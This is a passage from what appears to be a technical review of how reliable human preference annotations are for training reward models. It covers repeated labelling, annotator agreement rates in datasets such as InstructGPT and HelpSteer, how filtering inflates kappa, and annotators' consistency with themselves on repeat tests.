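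Sheng and colleagues tested repeated labelling by training decision trees on 12 public datasets in which some labels had been deliberately reversed. When labels were right 60% of the time and an unlabelled example cost three times as much as a label, five labels per example beat single labels on 11 datasets. On the twelfth, majority voting tied with single labels. This fits the arithmetic, which favors five labels per example once an unlabelled example costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a label.

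Their results for free examples don't fit the arithmetic as well. On a mushroom dataset, single labels on new examples worked better when labels were 80% accurate and the repeated-labelling set had 50 examples. But with 60% accuracy and 100 examples, repeated labelling worked better, which the arithmetic says should never happen when examples are free. This is probably because a decision tree divides its data into small groups and fits the label errors in each group instead of averaging them out. In later experiments that fine-tuned language models, new examples worked better.

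Accuracy also depended on which examples were relabelled. With 60% accurate labels, cycling through every example gave an average accuracy of 73.7% across the 12 datasets. Concentrating on examples where both the existing labels and the trained models were uncertain raised this to 79.5%. Relabelling the examples with the most evenly split votes worked badly. It used many labels on a few examples that would always look split, and never returned to examples on which the first few annotators had all made the same mistake.

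### Ranking models and measuring their accuracy

A developer who uses labels to test models faces a similar choice. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) asked how to divide a fixed number of labels among items to find the more accurate of two binary classifiers, such as two reward models. They proved that, when the number of labels is large enough, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. They also searched more than four billion settings numerically and found no exceptions with fewer labels.

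Suppose one reward model is truly right on 75% of pairs and another on 70%. With labels that are 84% accurate, the expected gap on the test set shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.4. Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority widens the gap to 4.3, an increase of 27%, but the same budget then covers a third as many pairs, so the random scatter grows by 73%. Labeling more pairs once each is better at every level of label accuracy, because a majority of three never widens the gap by more than 50%, which is less than the growth in scatter.

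The answer changes if the developer wants to know how accurate a model is. With single labels, the reward model that is right 75% of the time would appear to be right only 67% of the time, however many pairs the developer tested. Using the majority vote of three labels per pair would raise the measured figure to about 72%. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for measuring exact accuracy, and another for when unlabelled items are expensive. They also recommend collecting several labels on a small initial sample, so that the developer can find ambiguities and revise the instructions. The developer also needs some overlap to calculate the agreement rate used in the formula.

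In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend one rating per item for machine translation, but note that the better choice depends on whether translators or documents vary more. Three professional translators assessed every system's output on each of 181 documents, in English–German and English–Chinese. The researchers sampled from these ratings to simulate smaller studies, with either one rating per item or two ratings on half as many documents. They then checked how often a repeated study kept the direction of every significant difference between systems. They also advise giving every system's version of a document to the same translator, so that a translator's leniency doesn't give one system an advantage.

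Their data also show that agreement on single items can be a poor guide to agreement overall. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. The average tau between two translators' rankings of the systems was 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on a single document, but 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese when the rankings used all the documents they shared. The Chinese translators disagreed more than the German ones on individual documents but agreed more on which systems were best. Part of this reversal may come from the design, because each group of Chinese translators shared about 90 documents, while each German group shared about 25.

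### Close pairs

The derivation assumes that every disagreement is a mistake, which is wrong for close pairs. If 73% of people prefer the Spain response, agreement is only 61%, and the formula would count 100 labels as about 21 error-free ones. But these labels need no discount, because each accurately records one person's preference and the Bradley-Terry model needs the 73–27 split to estimate the gap in scores.

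A label can be more informative when the two responses are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label gives about the gap in scores is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that people prefer the first response. This is 0.20 when the gap is 1 and agreement is 61%, but only 0.045 when the gap is 3 and agreement is 91%, so a label on the low-agreement pair gives more than four times as much information about the gap. However, if the developer only wants to know which response is better, close pairs require many labels and the answer matters little.

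Correcting for noise can distort the predicted preference when people truly disagree. Wang, Liu and colleagues criticise robust DPO because it requires a precise estimate of the noise rate. They propose a loss that still finds the right answer when the developer overestimates the rate, but their derivation assumes that the better response would always win without noise. If people truly split 70–30 and nobody makes a mistake, but the developer assumes a 30% noise rate, both corrections push the predicted preference from 70% to 100%. The developer can't detect this from the agreement rate, because a 70–30 split in taste and a 30% error rate both produce 58% agreement.

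### Errors that annotators share

Shared errors raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose that every annotator wrongly prefers a long, padded response on 20% of pairs, and that on the rest they make independent mistakes and are right 84% of the time. The shared error raises agreement from 73% to 78%, and the formula's estimate of the value of 100,000 labels from 46,000 to 57,000, but it lowers the share of correct labels from 84% to 67%.

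If annotators all make the same error on one type of pair, a majority vote will repeat it on every pair of that type. Voting also makes a weaker shared tendency to err worse. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of being right on some type of pair, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

In 2008, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta challenged the 0.8 reliability threshold that Carletta had helped to popularise. They argued that machine learning can tolerate quite unreliable data if the disagreements look like random noise, but that data with a reliability above 0.8 can still be unsuitable if the disagreements form a pattern, because the model learns the pattern. Test labels from the same annotators may contain the same pattern, which makes the model look better than it is. A developer therefore needs to know how often annotators disagree, on which pairs, and in which direction.

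Dorner and Hardt's theorem relies on a related condition and can fail if the labels are less accurate on items where only the better classifier is right. This might happen if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its label errors. Collecting several labels per item can then help, provided that most annotators are still right on each item.

### Annotators of unequal skill

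A single agreement rate also hides differences between annotators. Suppose 68 out of 100 annotators are always right and the other 32 answer at random. Their average agreement is about 73%, the same as if all 100 were right 84% of the time. By the formula, 100,000 of their labels are equivalent to about 46,000 error-free ones. But if the developer could identify the 32 random annotators and drop their labels, 68,000 error-free labels would remain.

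A majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Sheng and colleagues calculated when this happens for three annotators of different accuracy. If the annotators are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so the two weaker annotators add almost nothing. If they are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the majority is right only 91% of the time, which is worse than the best annotator's 95%.

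Agreement between particular annotators can reveal who is more accurate, even without an answer key. If annotators i and j make independent mistakes, then

2A(i,j) − 1 = (2p(i) − 1) × (2p(j) − 1)

Suppose annotator 1 agrees with annotators 2 and 3 on 59% of pairs each, while annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other on 52%. The three values of 2A − 1 are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04. If all three annotators do better than chance, the only solution is that annotator 1 is right 95% of the time and the others are each right 60% of the time. When annotator 1 chooses the Spain response and the other two choose England, annotator 1 is probably right, because the odds in favour of Spain are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1.

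The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, extends this reasoning to many annotators and more than two labels. It has a table for each annotator showing how likely they are to record each label, given the correct label. An annotator who avoids hard choices would have a high probability of recording a tie when one response is better. The calculation starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's table from those labels, uses the tables to recalculate the probability that each label is correct, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

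*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to two preference datasets. In MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, the average estimated reliability was 0.65, and most annotators fell between 0.5 and 0.8. These values average over three possible labels, including ties, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Some annotators scored below 0.4, but mainly because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate, so a developer who dismissed people for low scores would often be acting on chance.

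The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as though it belonged to one person, so the six resulting scores, which ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, don't describe individual annotators.

The method also classified more pairs as ties than simple averaging did, 29% instead of 12% in MultiPref and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2. The researchers removed these pairs before training, which makes sense if the labels were mostly mistakes but discards useful information about small gaps if the pairs were close. Huang and colleagues say that the scores don't unfairly penalise annotators who judged many ambiguous pairs, but this is doubtful because each annotator has one table for all pairs and the model has no measure of how difficult a pair is.

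The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If most of a team prefers padded responses, the model treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. It then gives them high reliability scores and gives a low score to the annotator who correctly disagrees.

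## Agreement reported by published preference datasets

In most published preference data, two people agree on 60% to 80% of pairs. A few datasets have weighted kappas close to 0.9, but their developers calculated these after removing the labels that disagreed most.

The agreement rates from OpenAI's early projects are typical of the unfiltered figures. Stiennon and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 72% of comparisons in the summarisation data. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the annotators who produced the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following models.

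Anthropic reported a lower figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies or, in separate sessions, the more harmful one. The company's researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers by spot-checking how well they wrote, and hoped that varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

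*Safe RLHF* (2023), which presents a training method that treats helpfulness and safety separately, reports crowdworker agreement of 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. *TaP* (2025) describes a method for generating preference data labeled by language models. As a check, people judged the responses to 300 sampled prompts and agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time.

NVIDIA measures agreement in its HelpSteer datasets with quadratic-weighted kappa instead of an agreement rate. For HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same responses on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero, and HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same scale.

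| Dataset | Judgement | People compared | Agreement | Filtered first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Annotators with each other | 72% | No |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking of several responses | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% | None described |
| Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* | More helpful or more harmful reply | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% | Weakest preferences dropped |
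| *Safe RLHF* | Helpfulness; safety; one overall preference | Crowdworkers with each other | 69.0%; 66.5%; 61.7% | None described |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness of one response, 0 to 4 | At least three annotators per response | Weighted kappa 0.465 at first, 0.791 at the end | Only the later figure |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Preference, −3 to +3 | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.489 raw, 0.878 at the end | Only the later figure |
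| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Preference, −3 to +3 | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.890 | Yes |
| *TaP* | Better of two responses | People checking labels from language models | Nearly 80% | None described |

The table omits *Llama 2* because its agreement statistics, Gwet's AC1 and AC2, come from tests in which three people compared the finished model with its competitors. They don't measure the reliability of the more than one million comparisons that Meta used for training.

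### Harder pairs

Much of the variation in these figures could come from how difficult the pairs are to compare. OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on pairs with one human-written summary and one from an early model, but only about 65% of the time on two samples from the same reinforcement-learning policy. They reached 95% agreement after discussion, but that figure isn't comparable because their judgements were no longer independent. Among the annotators, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

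Stiennon and colleagues give an example of two summaries that are hard to compare. In the original post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. The first summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. The second says that she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the first inaccurate, since she never expresses doubts about trying on dresses, and the second accurate but too narrow. Four annotators chose the first and three chose the second, so only nine of the 21 possible pairs of annotators agree (43%).

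A dataset's average agreement rate depends on its mix of easy and hard pairs. Of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind OpenAI's last summarisation reward model, about 44% paired a human-written summary with a model's, and about 13% paired two samples from one reinforcement-learning policy. If the researchers' agreement rates are a guide, the same people following the same instructions would have agreed about 80% of the time on a dataset of only human-versus-model pairs, and about 65% of the time on one of only same-policy pairs.

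Comparisons also tend to get harder as models improve. Anthropic's team found that its reward models predicted people's choices less accurately when both replies had high scores. The team suggested that good replies are harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two good replies usually have similar scores. The first and third reasons also apply to human annotators, so agreement can fall during a campaign even if annotators remain just as careful.

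### How filtering produces agreement

Filtering raised weighted kappa in HelpSteer2-Preference from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.878. The developers first kept the three closest marks on each pair and discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then removed the 22% of remaining pairs whose average mark rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement, but it would improve agreement in almost any set of labels.

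With only two options, keeping the closest three of five labels gives perfect agreement even when annotators flip coins. The six-point scale gives nearly the same result. Suppose five annotators ignore the responses and each pick one of the six marks at random. At least three marks must fall on the same side of zero, and three marks on one side are never more than two points apart. The rule about wide gaps therefore never discards a pair. Across all 7,776 possible sets of five marks, the average squared gap between the three closest is about 1.03. The gap expected by chance, given the marks that survive, is about 9.12, so

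weighted kappa = 1 − 1.03 / 9.12 = 0.89

Five people clicking at random would thus match HelpSteer3-Preference's 0.890 and exceed the 0.843 from HelpSteer2-Preference's real annotators. The random score is higher than 0.843 partly because random marks use the whole scale, which raises the disagreement expected by chance, while the real annotators' marks cluster near the middle.

The raw kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489, and random marks would have given about zero, which is evidence that the HelpSteer annotators weren't guessing. The share of discarded pairs is also informative when only three people judged each pair, because the developer can't choose which three marks to keep. Three annotators marking at random would lose 72% of their pairs to the rule about wide gaps, although the remaining 28% would have a kappa of 0.83.

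Removing near-ties guaranteed 100% agreement on which response was better. On a scale without a zero, three marks within two points of each other can favor different responses only if each is −1 or +1, as in −1, −1, +1. These are also the only sets whose average rounds to zero, so the developers removed all of them. The final kappa of 0.878 therefore measured only how well annotators agreed on the strength of the preference, which a reward model trained only on "chosen" and "rejected" labels does not use.

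HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The developers then discarded about 10% of samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart.

| Quality | Correlation with helpfulness | Kappa before the last step | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
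| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

Discarding the samples improved agreement mainly on helpfulness and on correctness, which is almost the same rating. Removing careless work should have improved agreement on all five qualities, so the discarded samples seem to have been responses whose helpfulness was hard to judge more than the work of bad annotators.

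The earlier rise in HelpSteer2's helpfulness kappa, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for cases such as rating helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, which may have made annotators more consistent. But during the same period they began keeping only the three closest of up to five ratings, and their vendor removed the work of people who often disagreed with others. About half of all annotations were eventually excluded. The published figures don't show how much of the rise came from better judgements and how much from selection.

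Filtering can still be worthwhile, since some of the discarded labels must have been mistakes. But checking whether it helps requires evaluating the trained model, because a higher kappa on the remaining labels doesn't show that the model improved.

### Researchers, specialists and crowdworkers

In OpenAI's summarisation data, hired annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. On the part of the data that researchers had labelled most, the rates were 77% (±2 points) between annotators and researchers and 73% (±4 points) among researchers. If all disagreements were random mistakes, these rates would imply that annotators were right 90% of the time and researchers 84%. But the margins of error are wide enough that the two groups could be equally accurate, and the annotators had practised on items that showed them the researchers' choices. In the later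 comparisons of finished models, annotators agreed with researchers and with each other at the same rate, 73%.

OpenAI screened its main team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT with a test of how well they recognised harmful responses and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. It also hired a separate, unscreened group from the same vendors. Members of the unscreened group agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time against 72.6% for the screened group. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The two groups may have judged different comparisons, since the unscreened group produced none of the training data. People selected for their sensitivity to different groups may also notice more reasons to disagree.

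Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether reward models trained on some annotators' labels could predict the preferences of others. They split their annotators into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of preferences from annotators in the training groups and 69.6% from those in the group left out. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned from some annotators also applied to others. However, all the annotators had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so a group hired elsewhere might have differed more.

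HelpSteer3-Preference used specialists for part of its data. Annotators for science and mathematics needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. Kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general prompts. All three figures were calculated on filtered labels, and with the same filtering, five annotators choosing at random would have scored about the same. The figures therefore don't show whether specialists and generalists are equally consistent.

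Anthropic's 63% is the lowest figure for agreement between hired annotators and researchers on a choice between two options, and Anthropic's team called it poor compared with OpenAI's. But Anthropic's crowdworkers judged replies in open-ended conversations they had started on any topic they liked, while OpenAI's annotators compared short summaries of a single post. Anthropic also largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to the crowdworkers' intuitions. The gap could reflect less consistent annotators, a harder task or a vaguer standard.

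### Why the figures don't rank datasets

HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.890 is about twice the kappa of about 0.45 that corresponds to InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement, but most of that gap could come from filtering. HelpSteer2-Preference, which used the same scale and a similar procedure, had a raw kappa of 0.489. Even this isn't directly comparable with 0.45, because it gives partial credit when annotators differ slightly on preference strength.

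Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *Safe RLHF* reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. The responses came from the same round of collection in both cases. A group's agreement rate could therefore change by several points depending on whether the instructions left workers to weigh a helpful but risky answer against a safe but useless one.

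Datasets also differ in how many options annotators choose from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that its authors and hired annotators agreed 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another, but they were choosing the best of several texts, not the better of two. If there were four options, chance agreement would be 25% rather than the 50% expected with two, so 44% would be modestly better than chance.

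Weighted kappa also depends on how much of the scale annotators use. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the multilingual pairs had the lowest kappa, 0.857, against 0.896 for general prompts. But the multilingual annotators, who worked for a different vendor, gave milder preferences, and the standard deviation of the final marks was 1.70 for multilingual pairs and 2.04 for general ones. These figures imply that the average squared gap between annotators on the same pair was roughly 0.83 for multilingual pairs and 0.87 for general ones. The multilingual annotators therefore seem to have disagreed no more than the others, and their kappa was lower because their marks varied less overall.

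Agreement figures can be hard to compare even between datasets from the same developer. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports a kappa of 0.890 for its 40,476 pairs and lists HelpSteer2-Preference with 9,125 pairs and a kappa of 0.878. According to the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, however, 0.878 applies to the 7,118 pairs left after near-ties were removed, and the kappa for all 9,125 pairs was 0.843. The appropriate comparison is 0.843, because the HelpSteer3-Preference pairs also include near-ties.

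To compare two workforces fairly, a developer would have both judge the same pairs under the same instructions, and would calculate agreement before removing any data. Published figures are more useful within a single campaign, where they can show that one criterion causes more disagreement than another or that a new group of annotators differs from the old one. The groups must judge similar pairs, and the developer must treat ties and outliers the same way each time.

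Agreement rates can also help readers interpret a reward model's accuracy, but they aren't an upper limit on it. InstructGPT's reward models predicted about 72% of individual choices, almost exactly the rate at which annotators agreed with each other. If the disagreements were random mistakes, each annotator would be right about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would then match about 84% of the labels, because only one annotator's mistakes would lower its accuracy, whereas both annotators' mistakes lower the agreement rate.

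### Missing figures

Many papers that rely on human judgements report no agreement figure. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 language-processing conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. Only 46% reported agreement. Some of the others had a good reason, such as using a single annotator or settling disagreements by discussion. But even among papers that reported using more than one annotator, only 51% gave a figure. About 30% of papers explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote.

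These papers mostly used human judgements to test models, so the rate may be different for training data. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers that created datasets were more likely to describe quality controls, including agreement measures, than papers that evaluated models. Papers reported the number of items annotated for 86% of tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34% and mentioned training the annotators for 19%. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation.

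Reporting of agreement seems to have improved. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites an earlier review by Amidei and colleagues in which 18% of 135 papers on text generation gave an agreement figure. *LongEval* (2023) reports that 12 of 44 papers on summarising long documents, or 27%, gave one. The reviews cover different kinds of paper, so this rise is only a rough indication. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the reporting of annotation details in general improved until about 2021 and more slowly after that, even though a major group of conferences introduced a checklist for authors in 2022.

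Published agreement figures can also be uncertain or unclear. In the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, the median sample used to calculate agreement was 190 items. If two annotators agree on 73% of 190 balanced pairs, kappa is 0.46, with a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.59. The review gives two different sets of figures for its own annotators' agreement on yes-or-no questions. Its methods description gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, but a paragraph offered as a model for other researchers gives 73% and 0.54.

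## Whether annotators agree with themselves

When two annotators choose different responses, they may have different preferences, or one of them might choose differently an hour later. A developer can check by showing each annotator some preference pairs twice. Test-retest consistency, R, is the share of repeated pairs on which an annotator makes the same choice both times.

### How repeat tests work

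The developer gives an annotator some pairs they have already judged, mixed in with the ordinary work, without marking them as repeats or showing the earlier answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgements, or $250 on a budget of $5,000.

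The gap between the two judgements matters because annotators may remember their first answer. If an annotator remembers a share m of the pairs and simply repeats the earlier choice on those, then

measured consistency = m + (1 − m) × R

An annotator whose real consistency is 68% but who remembers and repeats their earlier answers on a fifth of the pairs will appear to be 74% consistent. A longer gap between the two rounds of labeling reduces this effect but leaves more time for the annotator's standards to change.

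Swapping the left and right responses the second time an annotator sees a pair keeps a habit of picking one side from inflating the self-agreement score. An annotator who always picks the left response would score 100% if the sides never changed and 0% if the developer swapped every pair. If the developer swaps half of the pairs, this annotator scores 50%, the same as someone flipping a coin, but comparing swapped with unswapped pairs reveals the habit.

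Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one annotator's consistency reliably, but this seems optimistic. With 20 repeats and a true consistency of 68%, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. That is too wide to decide whom to pay or dismiss, though an average over a whole workforce would be much more precise.

### Results from recent repeat tests

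*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has the most relevant test, because its participants chose between pairs of responses. The responses answered the participants' own past ChatGPT queries, and only one in each pair drew on stored personal information about the participant. Ten people returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

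The researchers selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, so participants were not changing their minds between nearly identical texts. However, the samples are small, so the 95% interval for the slight preferences runs from about 41% to 74%, and the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Repeated choices by the same person are also not fully independent, which adds to the uncertainty.

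Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer on the second occasion counted as not repeating the choice. They gave that answer for 18% of judgements in the main data. Someone who answered at random on the second occasion, choosing "about the same" 18% of the time and splitting the rest evenly between the two options, would match an earlier preference about 41% of the time. The observed 58.6% is therefore somewhat further above chance than a comparison with 50% suggests.

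Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs with strong preferences. They describe its 72.8% accuracy as approaching the participants' 73.9% consistency. But a model's accuracy can exceed that consistency, for the same reason that it can exceed agreement between annotators. If people's errors are random, a model that always predicted their stable preferences would match about 85% of these labels.

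Two other recent studies included hidden repeats, though their annotators weren't judging which response was better. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two annotators, both authors of the paper, marked uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate.

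| Study | Judgement | Gap | Repeats | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Preferred response | Three days | 75 from ten people | 68% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Overall similarity, 1 to 5 | At least 12 items | 24 from eight people | 67% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of form, 1 to 5 | At least 12 items | 24 from eight people | 75% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of meaning, 1 to 5 | At least 12 items | 24 from eight people | 79% |
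| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Annoying, legitimate or unsure | Later in the same batch | 40 per person in each batch | 76% and 84% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because chance would produce different rates in each study. Repeating an exact rating on a five-point scale is harder than repeating a choice between two sides, and all 72 of the repeated similarity ratings were within one point of the original. But those annotators had little time to forget their first ratings. Two rounds of about 40 items took about an hour in total, so twelve items could pass in about ten minutes. In the "rather than" study, the first annotator called about 80% of the 2026 uses legitimate, so random labels in that annotator's proportions would match about 65% of the time.

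In the similarity study, annotators repeated their own ratings of meaning as reliably as their ratings of form, but they agreed with each other much less on meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33) than on form (0.61). This would happen if each annotator had a steady but personal idea of when two texts mean the same thing, though 24 repeats are too few to establish that.

### Answers without a settled preference

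People can give different answers to the same question because they never had a view on it. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes, a concept they trace to the political scientist Philip Converse. In a 1964 study of public opinion, he found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. People without a view may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Annotators face similar pressure when the software requires a choice.

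A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a well-known example from psychology, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate". They care about both survival and death, but the wording affects how much weight they give each.

An annotator who would choose response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on it. A non-attitude gives the model nothing to learn, and a preference that depends on the wording of a prompt may teach the model to respond to the wording.

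Repeat tests alone can't distinguish a weak preference on every pair from firm preferences on some pairs and guesses on the rest. Suppose one annotator has a 75% chance of choosing the response they favour on every pair. They will make the same choice twice on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of pairs on average. A second annotator, who has firm preferences on a quarter of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest, will also make the same choice twice on 62.5% of pairs. A third judgement would not help, because both annotators would make the same choice all three times on about 44% of pairs. To tell them apart, the developer has to change the wording or context and see whether the answers change in a predictable way.

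### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from their own conversations with language models. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

The same annotator gave two similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which cases are included. A robustness check on a wider pool, with the same similarity threshold, gives 55%. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases had identical responses as well as matching prompts. In the other 71, the annotators may have given different scores because the responses differed, not because they were inconsistent.

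In 44 of these cases, the same model had also produced the response, so they are true repeats. One annotator scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The other five included four apparent lapses of attention, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's words.

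These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected only cases with large changes in score. Their classification method also partly determined the result. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not imagine a plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries this way.

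PluriHarms compares annotators' ratings of prompts that it treats as the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, annotators as a group rated the first request 15 points higher, so many of them may have seen a real difference between the two. A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability, because the average ratings were almost identical (48 and 49) but 22% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

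The study's most striking results use a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

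A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. Keeping only the more consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases.

Neither figure shows that the excluded annotators were unstable. Two questions in the dataset are about household objects that people use for self-injury, and one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to rate that version as less harmful. An annotator who always did so would be consistent, but the difference would raise the variance within the self-harm theme. Someone who gave every self-harm prompt a 90 would have a ratio of zero. Filtering by this ratio may therefore keep annotators who condemn whole topics and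 exclude those who distinguish between requests, which would also explain why the "consistent" group gave higher harm ratings.

The abstract also presents the 13-point gap between the two halves as the effect of filtering, but removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The verdicts come from simulations that drew five annotators per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. An appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half remained, but doesn't give the total. Keeping only the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11, so some prompts were probably close enough to the threshold to change with almost any selection of annotators.

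The researchers' statistical model gives another reason to doubt that removing annotators is the right remedy. Differences between annotators accounted for only about a tenth of the variance in the ratio, while differences between themes accounted for about half. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would improve a reward model "remains an open empirical question".

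### Separating instability from real difference

Consistent annotators can still disagree with each other because they hold different views or use a scale differently. Suppose one annotator's harm ratings fall between 60 and 100 and another's between 0 and 40, but both rank the prompts in the same order. If ratings above 50 count as harmful, they disagree about every prompt. Asking annotators which of two responses is better avoids this problem with scales, but asking them to rate how much better it is does not.

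Zamaraeva and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between their annotators reflects different reactions rather than different thresholds or random slips. If the second annotator had only needed more provocation than the first, everything that annoyed the second should also have annoyed the first, but only 19 of 66 such uses did. Random slips would produce some of this mismatch, but the annotators agreed with themselves about what was annoying far more often than with each other.

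With preference pairs, a developer can estimate the split from R and the agreement rate, A. Suppose each annotator has a stable preference on every pair and expresses it with probability q, choosing the other response by mistake the rest of the time. Then

R = q² + (1 − q)²

Two annotators with the same stable preference agree at this same rate. Two with opposite preferences agree only when exactly one of them slips, which has probability 2q(1 − q), or 1 − R. If s is the probability that two annotators share a stable preference, then

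A = sR + (1 − s)(1 − R)

and therefore

s = (A + R − 1) / (2R − 1)

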